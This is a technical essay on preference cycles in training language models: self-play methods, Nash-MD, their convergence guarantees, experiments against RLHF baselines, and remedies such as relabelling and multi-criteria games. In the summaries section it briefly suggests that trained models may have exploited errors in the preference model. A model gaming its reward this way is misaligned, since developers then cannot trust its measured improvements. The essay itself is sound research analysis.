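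### When the voters are one person's moods, criteria or errors

One person whose moods switched among the three rankings in 40/35/25 proportions would produce the same pairwise table and lottery. Brandl and colleagues point out that the lottery satisfies both axioms even if individual preferences are not transitive. But the axioms and distortion limits were attractive as ways to treat a group of people well, and that reason doesn't apply when the rankings come from one person's moods, criteria or errors.

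Moods are the closest match. A person might want an assistant that serves them well across all their moods, and the distortion limit would apply to their average satisfaction if they chose by a Bradley-Terry model within each mood. But a chatbot can ask what the person wants today, while a lottery would match their current first choice only 34.5 percent of the time. Fairness is also a weaker reason to randomize here, because a person who gets a worse answer in one mood can get a better one in another.

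The voting analogy is weaker for criteria than for people. For May's 17 students, who formed a cycle by counting attributes and did not waver, the lottery would choose each partner with probability one third. Voting rules count voters equally because people have equal standing, but there is no such reason to count intelligence, looks and wealth equally. The result also depends on how someone divides up the attributes. If the students had treated verbal and mathematical ability as separate attributes, with the partners in the same order on both, Z's win over X would have become a tie and the cycle would have disappeared. An annotator who cares about accuracy, clarity and length can say how much each one matters, so asking for those weights makes more sense than drawing a response at random.

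Errors should not influence the result. Suppose a person's utilities are stable and their labels vary only because of Bradley-Terry noise. With enough labels on each pair, developers could recover the utilities up to a constant and pick the best response. Gölz and colleagues note that this would reduce the distortion to 1. The game would not improve on that result, because its equilibrium picks the Condorcet winner, which is also the response with the highest utility.

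With few labels, labeling errors can make the game's choice of response random. If each pair among three responses is labeled once and the labels form a cycle, the lottery picks each response with probability one third, including the one the person likes least. A reward model fitted to those three labels would do no better, because it would score the responses equally, so the useful step is to collect more labels.

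## Self-play training: what it computes and what the experiments show

With three responses, a few lines of algebra give the equilibrium of the preference game. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so developers have to approach it through training. The model samples responses, a judge compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win more often. When preferences form a cycle, the result depends on whether developers keep the last policy, the best one, or an average of them all.

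### The update on a three-way cycle

When each prompt gets a single response, the self-play method SPO comes down to one rule, which Swamy and colleagues take from an older algorithm called Hedge. Each update multiplies the probability of every response y by

exp(η × m(y))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here m(y) is the average margin of y over a response drawn from the current policy, and η is the step size.

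Suppose the preferences are those in the job-offer example, where each response leads the next by a margin of 1/3. The policy starts at 50 percent A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and the step size is 1.

| | Start | Average margin | Multiplier | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.500 | (0.3 − 0.2)/3 = 0.033 | 1.034 | 0.516 |
| **B** | 0.300 | (0.2 − 0.5)/3 = −0.100 | 0.905 | 0.271 |
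| **C** | 0.200 | (0.5 − 0.3)/3 = 0.067 | 1.069 | 0.213 |

C has the largest multiplier because it beats A, the most common response. As C becomes more common, B starts to gain because it beats C. Then A, which beats B, becomes the most common response again, but the policy is now farther from the equilibrium than when it began.

| Updates | Current policy (A, B, C) | Average of all policies so far |
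|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.39, 0.16, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 |
| 18 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.22, 0.42 |
| 27 | 0.23, 0.60, 0.17 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.38 |
| 36 | 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.32 |

After 36 updates, the current policy has gone once around the cycle and is easier to beat than it was at the start. A policy that always answers C now beats it 56.1 percent of the time, up from 53.3 percent. But the average policy has come close to the equilibrium of one third each, and no response beats it more than 50.5 percent of the time.

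The policy moves outward because each update lowers the product of the three probabilities. This product is largest, at 1/27, when they are equal, and it approaches zero as any one of them does. In this cycle the three average margins always sum to zero, so applying the multipliers leaves the product unchanged. But because the exponential function curves upward, the multipliers also raise the sum of the probabilities slightly above 1 (to 1.002 in the first update). Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then shrinks all three, which lowers the product. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

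The average policy improves because the updates accumulate. Each update adds η × m(y), plus a term shared by all responses, to the logarithm of y's probability. Over T updates, the gap between two responses' log-probabilities therefore changes by ηT times the difference in their average margins. If the gaps grow more slowly than T, those differences shrink toward zero. All three responses then do equally well against the average policy, as they must at this equilibrium.

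### Why one player is enough

The usual way to solve a two-player game by training is to have two no-regret algorithms play each other. An algorithm has no regret if its average payoff eventually matches what the best fixed choice would have earned against the same opponents. When both players use one, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play in the preference game needs only one copy of the model. If both players start with the same policy, the symmetry of the game gives them the same payoffs, so they make the same update and remain identical. Developers can therefore drop the second player and compare the model's responses with each other. This also avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

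The guarantee holds because a policy's margin against itself is always zero, so the algorithm's regret relative to always giving some response z is z's total margin over all the policies it passed through. Dividing by the number of updates gives z's margin over the average policy. If the algorithm is no-regret, this margin can't stay above zero for any z, so in the limit no response beats the average policy.

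The theorem also gives a convergence rate. For a task with H steps and |A| possible actions at each, and with a suitable step size, the average policy after T updates is within 8H√(log|A|/T) of an equilibrium. For one choice among three responses, this guarantees an error below 0.1 after about 7,000 updates. The worked example reached that error much sooner, so the guarantee is conservative.

Self-play can be faster when no cycle interferes. If one response beats every other by at least some margin, and no other pair differs by more than that margin, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. The probabilities of the losing responses also fall exponentially, so the last policy is as good as the average policy. But the guaranteed error grows in proportion to the number of possible policies, which makes the guarantee weak for language models.

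#### The average in theory, one policy in practice

The theoretical version of SPO returns a mixture of all the policies from training. To answer a prompt, it would pick one of them at random and sample a response from it. The practical version returns whichever single policy does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

The difference matters when preferences form a cycle. Of the 37 policies in the worked example, even the hardest to beat loses to some fixed response 53.1 percent of the time, hardly better than the starting policy. A developer who picked one of them would give up nearly all the benefit of averaging. Swamy and colleagues note that other no-regret algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, make the last policy converge too, but they use standard reinforcement learning algorithms in their experiments.

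### How Nash-MD makes the last policy converge

Munos and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose last policy would be usable, because storing many copies of a language model is expensive. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has two steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model by raising their probabilities to the powers 1 − ητ and ητ, multiplying them together, and rescaling. The number τ is the weight of the KL penalty.
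2. Update the blend with the exponential rule, scoring each response by its win probability against the blend.

The first step pulls the policy back toward the reference model each time, which counteracts the outward drift. If π* is the equilibrium of the penalized game, the theorem states that

KL(π*, next policy) ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL(π*, current policy) + 2η²

Each update multiplies the distance by 1 − ητ and then adds at most 2η². If the step size falls at the right rate, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

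That limit can be too loose to help in practice. In their summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps, for which the formula gives 12.5. At that distance, the trained policy could give the equilibrium's typical responses less than 1/200,000 of their equilibrium probability. The real distance may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas the practical version updates a neural network. The practical version also blends the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a different distribution from blending whole responses.

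#### The penalty does most of the work

Nash-MD differs from ordinary self-play by including a penalty and by using a blend as the opponent instead of the current policy. In the job-offer cycle, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the effect. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time, the step size is 1, and τ is 0.01, then near the equilibrium Nash-MD and self-play with the same penalty both shrink their distance from it by about 0.5 percent per update. If τ is 0.001, both spiral outward until the developer reduces the step size.

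Munos and colleagues don't expect the last policy of plain self-play to converge, but they also report a proof by Shani and colleagues that self-play with the penalty does. The speed of convergence depends on the smallest positive probability in the reference model. That probability is tiny for a language model, so convergence could be too slow to be useful. Nash-MD's guarantee does not depend on this probability.

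#### What the penalized equilibrium is

The penalty also changes the target. At the penalized equilibrium, the probability of each response is proportional to

μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

where μ is the reference model. A response that the reference model never gives remains impossible, however many annotators prefer it. If the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the equilibria in the job-offer cycle are as follows.

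| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.0% |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 50.5% |
| Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 53.8% |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 53.3% |

With τ = 0.1, perfect training would produce a policy slightly easier to beat than the model the developers started with. Always answering C would beat this policy, but in the penalized game, the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the gain in win rate. People comparing the responses would not apply that penalty. So when a developer reports that the last policy converges, the guarantee that no alternative beats it holds only once the penalty is included, and a strong penalty can make that guarantee of little use.

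### Which population tools are still useful

Systems for competitive games keep past versions as opponents, add agents that search for weaknesses, and sometimes play a mixture of everything they have trained, but preference training needs much less of this.

SPO's theorem requires comparisons only with the current policy. Nash-MD adds the reference model, which developers already keep for the penalty. Neither method needs past versions as opponents, whereas fictitious play would require samples from every earlier policy.

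SPO's practical version does keep a queue of 10 to 1,000 recent attempts at the task, and rewards each new attempt by how many of them it beats. The queue resembles a population of opponents, but its purpose is to reduce the amount of sampling. It works only when every attempt is at the same task. A chatbot answers different prompts, and comparing an answer about a job offer with one about cooking would be meaningless, so for chatbots Swamy and colleagues sample at least two responses to each prompt and compare those.

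Averaging remains necessary if preferences form a cycle and training has no penalty. The exact method is to keep every saved policy and draw one at random for each answer. Munos and colleagues tried a substitute that takes fewer resources, averaging the networks' parameters over time. This doesn't produce the average policy, because a network's outputs don't vary in proportion to its parameters. In two runs judged by a larger language model, the averaged network beat the last policy 66 percent and 48 percent of the time. Both averaged networks lost to the best version of Nash-MD.

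Developers also need a way to find good responses. A multiplicative update can't raise a probability of zero, and a response that the model almost never samples will rarely be compared with others. Exploiters in a StarCraft league search for strong new strategies, but encouraging a single model to vary its answers can serve the same purpose.

### What the experiments compared

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a choice among three options and on simulated robots. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used SPO to train a language model to name a colour, and Munos and colleagues used NLHF to train one to write summaries. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a scoring model that can represent cycles, tested it on cyclic comparisons, and then used it to train a chatbot.

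| Experiment | Where the cycle came from | Judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | Researchers built it | Programmed rule | New samples and new labels |
| Robot with cyclic goals | Researchers built it | Programmed rule | None |
| Three colours | Researchers built it | Invented voters | New samples, fixed reward model |
| Cyclic comparisons | Researchers built it | AI ratings | No policy training |
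| Summaries | No cycle established | PaLM 2 | New samples, fixed reward model |
| Chatbot training | No cycle established | GPT-4 Turbo | New samples, fixed reward model |

People did not judge the final outputs in any of these experiments. They supplied labels only at earlier stages, for example the comparisons of summaries that Munos and colleagues used to train their preference model.

### Cycles that researchers built

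#### Three options

In the simplest test, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups in varying proportions. Each group preferred one option to another and was indifferent on the other two pairs. The paper describes these groups as internally transitive, but no ranking fits one strict preference and two ties. The same is true of the three annotator types in NLHF's example. The pooled table is still realistic, because its three margins are the groups' shares and sum to 1, the maximum possible when each person has a consistent ranking. At the equilibrium, each option's probability is the share of one group.

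SPO matched the equilibrium almost exactly for all the proportions the researchers tried, while the reward-model baseline usually settled on a single option. The baseline was demanding because they kept refitting its reward model on new comparisons. But they report the average choice over all 50 million training steps. The worked example shows that an average can be right while every individual policy is wrong, so this result confirms the theorem about averages but doesn't show that SPO produced a good single policy.

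The baseline's failure may also depend on its settings. The researchers refitted the reward model after every 16 policy updates. Refitting less often made the policy settle on one option too early, and refitting more often made training unstable. They give a theoretical reason why frequent refitting could reach the equilibrium on average, so the result doesn't rule out reward models in general.

#### A robot that circles

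The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A programmed rule compared the robot's final positions in two attempts. An attempt lost if the other finished ahead of it around the centre by no more than an eighth of a turn. The rule also rewarded the robot for getting at least 10 units from the centre. Because the rule treats all directions alike, the robot should go in each direction equally often at equilibrium.

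As training went on, the robot's final position moved repeatedly around a circle of radius 10. Swamy and colleagues describe this as matching the equilibrium on average. It also illustrates the cycling in the worked example, because the policy favours some directions at any given time and those directions keep changing. A single policy saved from the run would give a robot that walks in much the same direction each time.

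#### Three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour from red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons from invented voters. In the cyclic case, three equally common rankings formed a balanced cycle. The model trained with SPO named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF named one arbitrary colour every time.

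The two methods also differed in ways unrelated to the game. The researchers trained SPO for 30 epochs (passes over the data) and RLHF for 4, with different batch sizes and learning rates. They increased the reward for varied output in SPO, and they filled 10 percent of each SPO batch with an even mix of the three colours. Neither method had a KL penalty, which would have made RLHF less likely to settle on one colour when the colours' scores were nearly tied. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the variety came from the game.

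Here SPO returned a mixture of all the policies from training, as the theorem requires, so the even split may describe the mixture rather than any single model. The mixture is a valid output, but a developer would have to store all those models to use it.

The same study provides better evidence that the methods have different targets. After training on the five-voter example, which has no cycle, SPO chose blue, the majority's favourite, and RLHF chose red, which has the highest Borda score.

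#### Comparisons that switch criteria

Zhang and colleagues represent each response by a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers, we can picture each response as an arrow from the centre of a circle. The model's log odds that people prefer response i to response j are

length of i × length of j × sin(angle from i to j)

Three arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, form a cycle. If the square of their length is 0.8, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, as in the job-offer table. If the second number is the same for every response, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With more pairs of numbers, the model can represent any pairwise table with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together must process every pair.

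To test it, the researchers built cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for triples in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. They then labelled each pair by its own criterion, so that the labels formed a cycle. The new model predicted 100 percent of the labels in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0 and 62.9 percent.

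The test shows that the model can fit a cycle, but the cycles weren't anyone's actual preferences. The researchers created them by switching criteria from pair to pair. A person who applied any one of the four criteria to every pair would have given consistent answers. Zhang and colleagues also give examples that they describe as cyclic without a change of criteria. Since each response has a fixed rating on each criterion, such a cycle would have to come from how a judge combines the ratings.

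The Bradley-Terry results are also better than the paper's comparison to random guessing suggests. A ranking can match at most two of the three links in a cycle, so Bradley-Terry could not score above 66.7 percent if the test counts all links equally. In three of the four datasets, it came fairly close to that limit.

On ordinary comparisons, the new model's advantage was smaller and less consistent. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with an 8-billion-parameter base model. RewardBench scores each pair separately, so these gains don't show that the data contain cycles. They could also come from the model's use of several numbers per response, which can let it fit ordinary preferences more flexibly.

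### Summaries judged by another model

Munos and colleagues ran the main test of NLHF on natural language data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. It matched human choices on about 78 percent of test comparisons, slightly better than the 76 percent of a reward model of the same size. They then trained a smaller summarizing model against various opponents and had PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, compare the resulting summaries with those produced by RLHF.

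| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% |
| Blend with 25% | 51.9% |
| Blend with 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Blend with 50% | 50.1% |
| Blend with 62.5% | 43.6% |
| Blend with 75% | 28.4% |
| Starting model only | 14.8% |

Each figure has a sampling error of about 2.3 percentage points, so plain self-play and RLHF were roughly equal, and the best blend did clearly better. But the win rates rise and fall between neighbouring blends by more than sampling error would explain, which suggests that they also depend on chance differences between training runs. Picking the best of six blends therefore probably overstates the advantage.

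Other differences make the comparison hard to interpret. The RLHF model was trained with a reward model instead of a preference model, and with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 0.008. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one approach is better.

The result also depended on the judge. Self-play beat RLHF 74.1 percent of the time when the judge was the preference model used in training, with the KL penalty included, but only 48.9 percent of the time when the judge was PaLM 2. The penalty may explain some of the gap, but training that exploited errors in the preference model would also produce a gap. Even an exact equilibrium may not serve people well if it is computed from inaccurate preferences.

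There is also little sign of a cycle for the game to resolve. The model trained with the 12.5 percent blend beat each of the 13 others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. There are cycles among the other models. For example, RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat the 50 percent blend, and that blend beat RLHF. But the win rates were 51.1, 50.1 and 50.1 percent, so these differences are well within sampling error. The results don't rule out cycles among individual summaries, which the researchers did not test for.

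The model trained against only the starting model did poorly, even though it also learned from its own new samples. It lacked an opponent that improved. It beat the starting model 94.3 percent of the time, so it had little left to learn from that opponent. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned to exploit the preference model's errors about that one opponent. Either explanation is a good reason to update the opponent, and neither involves a cycle.

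### Separating the game from fresh samples

Self-play usually both replaces the reward with a game and trains on new responses from the current model instead of a fixed set of old ones. New responses help even when preferences are perfectly consistent.

Swamy and colleagues give an example in which a model fills in the sentence "The … orbits around the …". In the only labelled comparison, "Moon, Earth" is preferred to "Moon, Sun". The model occasionally starts with "Earth" by mistake. One version of the model always writes "Earth" as the second word, which gives "The Earth orbits around the Earth" after that mistake. Another writes "Sun" after "Earth" and "Earth" after "Moon". Both versions give the labelled sentences the same probabilities, so a method that uses only those probabilities can't distinguish them. Comparing new samples from the two versions would show which is better.

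Fresh samples can also make training with a reward model more like self-play. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons among samples from the current policy ranks responses by their win rate against that policy. At the start of the worked example, these win rates are 51.7 percent for A, 45.0 for B and 53.3 for C, so the reward model would rank C first, then A, then B, the same order that SPO's update uses. Refitting the model after every small step would send the policy around the cycle in the same direction as SPO.

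A reward model fitted only once can't do this. Swamy and colleagues prove it with a table in which a leads b by a margin of 0.4, b leads c by 1, and c leads a by 1. The equilibrium gives a and b the same probability. They assume that the fitted reward puts b first and ties a with c, but c should score higher than a because its Borda score is higher. Their conclusion still holds because b scores higher than a, so RLHF would favour b. However, the margins sum to 2.4, far above the limit of 1 for consistent people, so pooling such people's preferences couldn't produce this example.

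#### Tasks with fresh labels for both methods

The continuous-control experiments come closest to a fair comparison, because both SPO and the reward model received new labels throughout training. In one set of tasks, the judge preferred whichever attempt earned more reward, so the preferences contained no cycle. SPO still matched or outperformed the reward model. SPO could use the comparisons directly, while the reward model had to learn the reward from them.

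When Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They suggest that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise. SPO's sensitivity to noise is a disadvantage with human feedback, where many apparent cycles are probably noise.

SPO also did better on a task in which a simulated robot had to earn as much as possible in the first three quarters of an attempt but stay below a limit in the last quarter. The baseline's reward model couldn't represent this condition well because it scored each moment separately. Again, the advantage did not come from a cycle, since a reward model that scored whole attempts could represent the condition well.

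In a further test, the researchers stopped updating the reward model partway through training, and its performance fell consistently. This shows how much fresh labels help within the same method. Of the tasks in which both methods had fresh labels, only the three-option task had a cycle, which the researchers had built in.

#### Changing only the scorer

Zhang and colleagues provide a more useful comparison for chatbots. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with new samples in each, and changed only the model that scored the responses. One scorer used Bradley-Terry, which can't represent a cycle, and the other used their new model, which can. They also tried two training rules, an existing self-play method called SPPO and their own GPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. The benchmark also reports a win rate that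 corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Scorer size and training rule | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, cyclic scorer | Length-corrected, Bradley-Terry | Length-corrected, cyclic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

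Before training, the chatbot won about 23 percent of comparisons, with or without correction for length. Training with the Bradley-Terry scorer, which assumes no cycles, raised the length-corrected rate by 17 to 19 points. Using a scorer that can represent cycles instead lowered that rate by 1 to 4 points and raised the uncorrected rate by 1 to 4. So nearly all of the improvement came from training that assumed no cycles.

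Answer length explains much of the remaining difference. In one run with the cyclic scorer, the chatbot's answers became about two thirds longer, and its score on MT-Bench, another benchmark, fell from 8.03 to 7.54 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their scorer may favour comprehensive answers because it captures several aspects of quality. When they adjusted GPO for length and trained for one round, the length-corrected rates were almost identical, at 45.55 percent with the cyclic scorer and 45.51 percent with Bradley-Terry.

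The same table also compares the two training rules. SPPO rewards a response for its win probability against samples from the current policy. GPO rewards it for its average log odds, and with a Bradley-Terry scorer, the log odds are just the difference between two scores:

average of r(y) − r(y′) over samples y′ = r(y) − average r

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the opponent has no effect on which responses GPO favours. With this scorer, GPO is ordinary reward maximization on fresh samples, and comparing it with SPPO shows what the win-rate payoff adds. Zhang and colleagues report that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO, but their figures for the Bradley-Terry scorers are mixed. After three rounds, GPO was about 2 points ahead on both measures with the 2-billion-parameter scorer and about 2 points behind on both with the larger one. With the samples and the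 scorer held fixed, the win-rate payoff therefore made no consistent difference. The two rules are not perfectly matched, though, because GPO's log odds vary more widely than win probabilities, so GPO may have taken larger steps.

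## Other remedies, matched to the source of the cycle

The equilibrium of the preference game depends only on the table, not on what caused the cycle in it. A developer who knows the cause can often address it directly, for example by correcting a mistaken label. If two groups of users disagree, they may need different answers.

### Noise and near-ties: check the doubtful labels

Extra labels reduce noise, but close comparisons need the most labels and benefit the least from them. If 90 percent of annotators prefer one response, a majority vote of three labels will favor it 97 percent of the time. If only 55 percent prefer it, developers need about 270 labels for the majority to favor it 95 percent of the time, and a mistake would disappoint only slightly more people than the right choice. So it makes sense to accept near-ties and collect extra labels for comparisons where the current label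 is probably wrong.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a way to find such comparisons. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and worked through about a million of them in eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs that language models have labelled.
2. Test it on pairs that people have labelled carefully, using search engines to check facts and other tools to run code.
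3. For each human-labelled pair, retrieve similar unchecked pairs: eight if the reward model chose wrongly, and fewer the more confident it was in the right choice. A correct choice with 60 percent confidence brings in four pairs, and one with 95 percent confidence brings in one.
4. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

They then filtered the remaining pairs automatically and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them, using only the Bradley-Terry objective. One model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 percent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model they compared it with had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8 percent. Better data therefore produced a large gain without changing the assumption that each response has one score. But the benchmarks measure how often a model picks the right response, so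 they don't show whether the new labels contain fewer cycles.

The automatic filter could also remove real cycles. It keeps a pair without relabelling if the reward model gives its label a high probability. But a Bradley-Terry model can't give all three links of a cycle a probability above one half, so the filter always sends at least one link back for checking, even if the cycle reflects a real disagreement. This is harmless for questions with a right answer but riskier for matters of taste. Developers could exempt pairs that involve taste by using the dataset's notes on how objective and how controversial each preference is.

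### Several rankings in one chooser: fit a mixture

If one chooser switches between consistent rankings, correcting individual labels won't help, because each label may accurately reflect the ranking in use at the time. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to AI models' choices can instead recover the rankings themselves. It gives each ranking k a weight w_k, a probability α_k of tossing a coin, and Bradley-Terry scores s_k:

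P(i ≻ j) = Σ_k w_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(s_k(j) − s_k(i)))]

The coin toss covers cases where an AI model declines to judge an ethical dilemma and picks at random.

The number of rankings is hard to estimate. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number (which counts rankings with little weight as less than one) ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five, the most the researchers allowed. The highest estimates may therefore reflect this limit more than the model.

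Separating the rankings lets a developer decide what to do with each one. For example, DeepSeek's conflicting positions for Denver come from different rankings of cities. Both positions are wrong, and a developer can correct them by looking up the population, but not by using a lottery over answers. For the moral dilemmas, a developer would have to choose a ranking or ask users which considerations matter to them.

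Chawla and colleagues did not train a policy on the rankings they found, so their method is so far only a diagnostic tool. For each set of 50 items, answering every version of every question once takes 9,800 comparisons, and they collected several answers to each. A person could do this only for a much smaller set of responses.

### Conflicting criteria: keep them separate

Criteria can produce cycles when each one counts as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found such cycles in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, using published results for 23 language models on accuracy and on efficiency measures such as response time. In formal logic, three of the models ranked as follows.

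| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| **Response time** | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| **Response length** | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but 23 models make 1,771 possible trios, so each subject had many chances to produce one. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, the rankings in every subject fitted a pattern that rules out majority cycles. Voters' rankings follow the same pattern when they place parties on a line from left to right.

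Counting votes between measures also ignores the size of the differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 in formal logic because it answers 0.08 seconds sooner and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, even though its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. If a user can say how much a second of waiting is worth in accuracy, each model gets a single total score and the cycle disappears.

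Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles without requiring weights, but it makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. In the subject of world history, adding Llama-2 to the comparison moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results had changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

#### A game with several criteria

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate within a game. Its target builds on the Blackwell winner, the policy with the best worst-case win rate when the opponent chooses both the criterion and the rival response.

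Ordinary self-play doesn't solve this game. Suppose there are two responses, X and Y, and X is always more accurate while Y is always shorter. A policy that must be chosen first does best by giving each response half the time. A rival that always gives X then wins on accuracy 75 percent of the time, so the policy can guarantee only 25 percent on each criterion. If the policy were chosen after the rival's probabilities were known, it could match them and win 50 percent of the time on both criteria. With one criterion, the policy can guarantee 50 percent whether it is chosen first or second, and the proof that self-play works relies on this.

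The target can also give too much weight to the worst case. In May's experiment on marriage partners, X was the most intelligent, Y the best-looking and Z the richest, and each came last on one attribute. The Blackwell winner chooses each partner a third of the time, as the preference game does for a student who counts attributes. But its guaranteed win rate is only one in six, because an opponent can always pick X and judge by intelligence. A policy that never chooses X has a guaranteed win rate of zero, however good it is otherwise.

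Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the opponent for moving away from a reference model, and call the resulting target the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. The penalty also gives a formula for the best opponent, so developers don't have to train one. Their algorithm, PROSPER, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and from the reference model.
2. Have an AI judge compare them on each item of a checklist written for that prompt.
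3. Find the item on which the policy does worst, giving more weight to the reference responses that beat it.
4. Train the policy toward responses that do well on that item against those opponents.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way, then had GPT-5 mini judge its answers on two sets of test prompts.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
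| No further training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Weighted total of checklist scores | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with a fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Separate verdicts improved on a single overall verdict by 5 points on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. The weighted total did poorly, but that comparison also changed the judge from one that compares two responses to one that scores each response alone. Weighting scores can't create cycles if every response to a prompt gets the same weights, because totals always have an order, although the paper argues that weighting can itself lead to cycles.

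Zhang and colleagues also measured cycles directly, using 100 prompts and several responses to each. Judging each checklist item separately reduced the share of prompts with a cycle but did not eliminate cycles. They averaged five verdicts per comparison and showed the responses in both orders, which removes some of the noise. But they did not estimate how many cycles the remaining noise would produce. Even when a judge has consistent preferences, occasional errors can create cycles, and the chance of at least one rises with the number of responses. Judging items separately also takes more calls to the judge, at least 30 per pair of responses for a six-item checklist, compared with five for an overall verdict.

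### Disagreeing annotators: share out the responses

When a cycle comes from people who want different things, one option is to give each response in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. Picking an annotator at random and giving their favourite does this exactly, but it requires everyone's first choice, which pairwise comparisons don't directly record. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approximates these proportions from the pooled comparison table alone.

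Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each alternative. The share of people who rank A first therefore can't exceed A's lowest win probability against any other response. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every response and make the policy's probabilities proportional to the limits. For the 40/35/25 population, the calculation is:

- A wins 0.65 against B and 0.40 against C, so its limit is 0.40.
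- B wins 0.35 against A and 0.75 against C, so its limit is 0.35.
- C wins 0.60 against A and 0.25 against B, so its limit is 0.25.

The limits sum to 1, so the policy gives A 40 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 25 percent, which exactly matches the first-choice shares. The preference game gives A 50 percent, B 20 percent and C 30 percent.

The exact match depends on this population having the strongest cycle that consistent people can produce. Usually the table doesn't determine the first-choice shares. Suppose half of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The method gives each response a third of the time in both cases, even though nobody ranks B first in the first population and nobody ranks A first in the second.

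Kim and colleagues prove that each group's favourite gets at least the group's proportional share divided by the sum of the limits. In the tied example the limits sum to 1.5, so each favourite gets at least two thirds of its group's share. But they also show that with M responses, no method that uses only the pooled table can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, which is 2 percent for 100 responses.

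#### What proportionality costs

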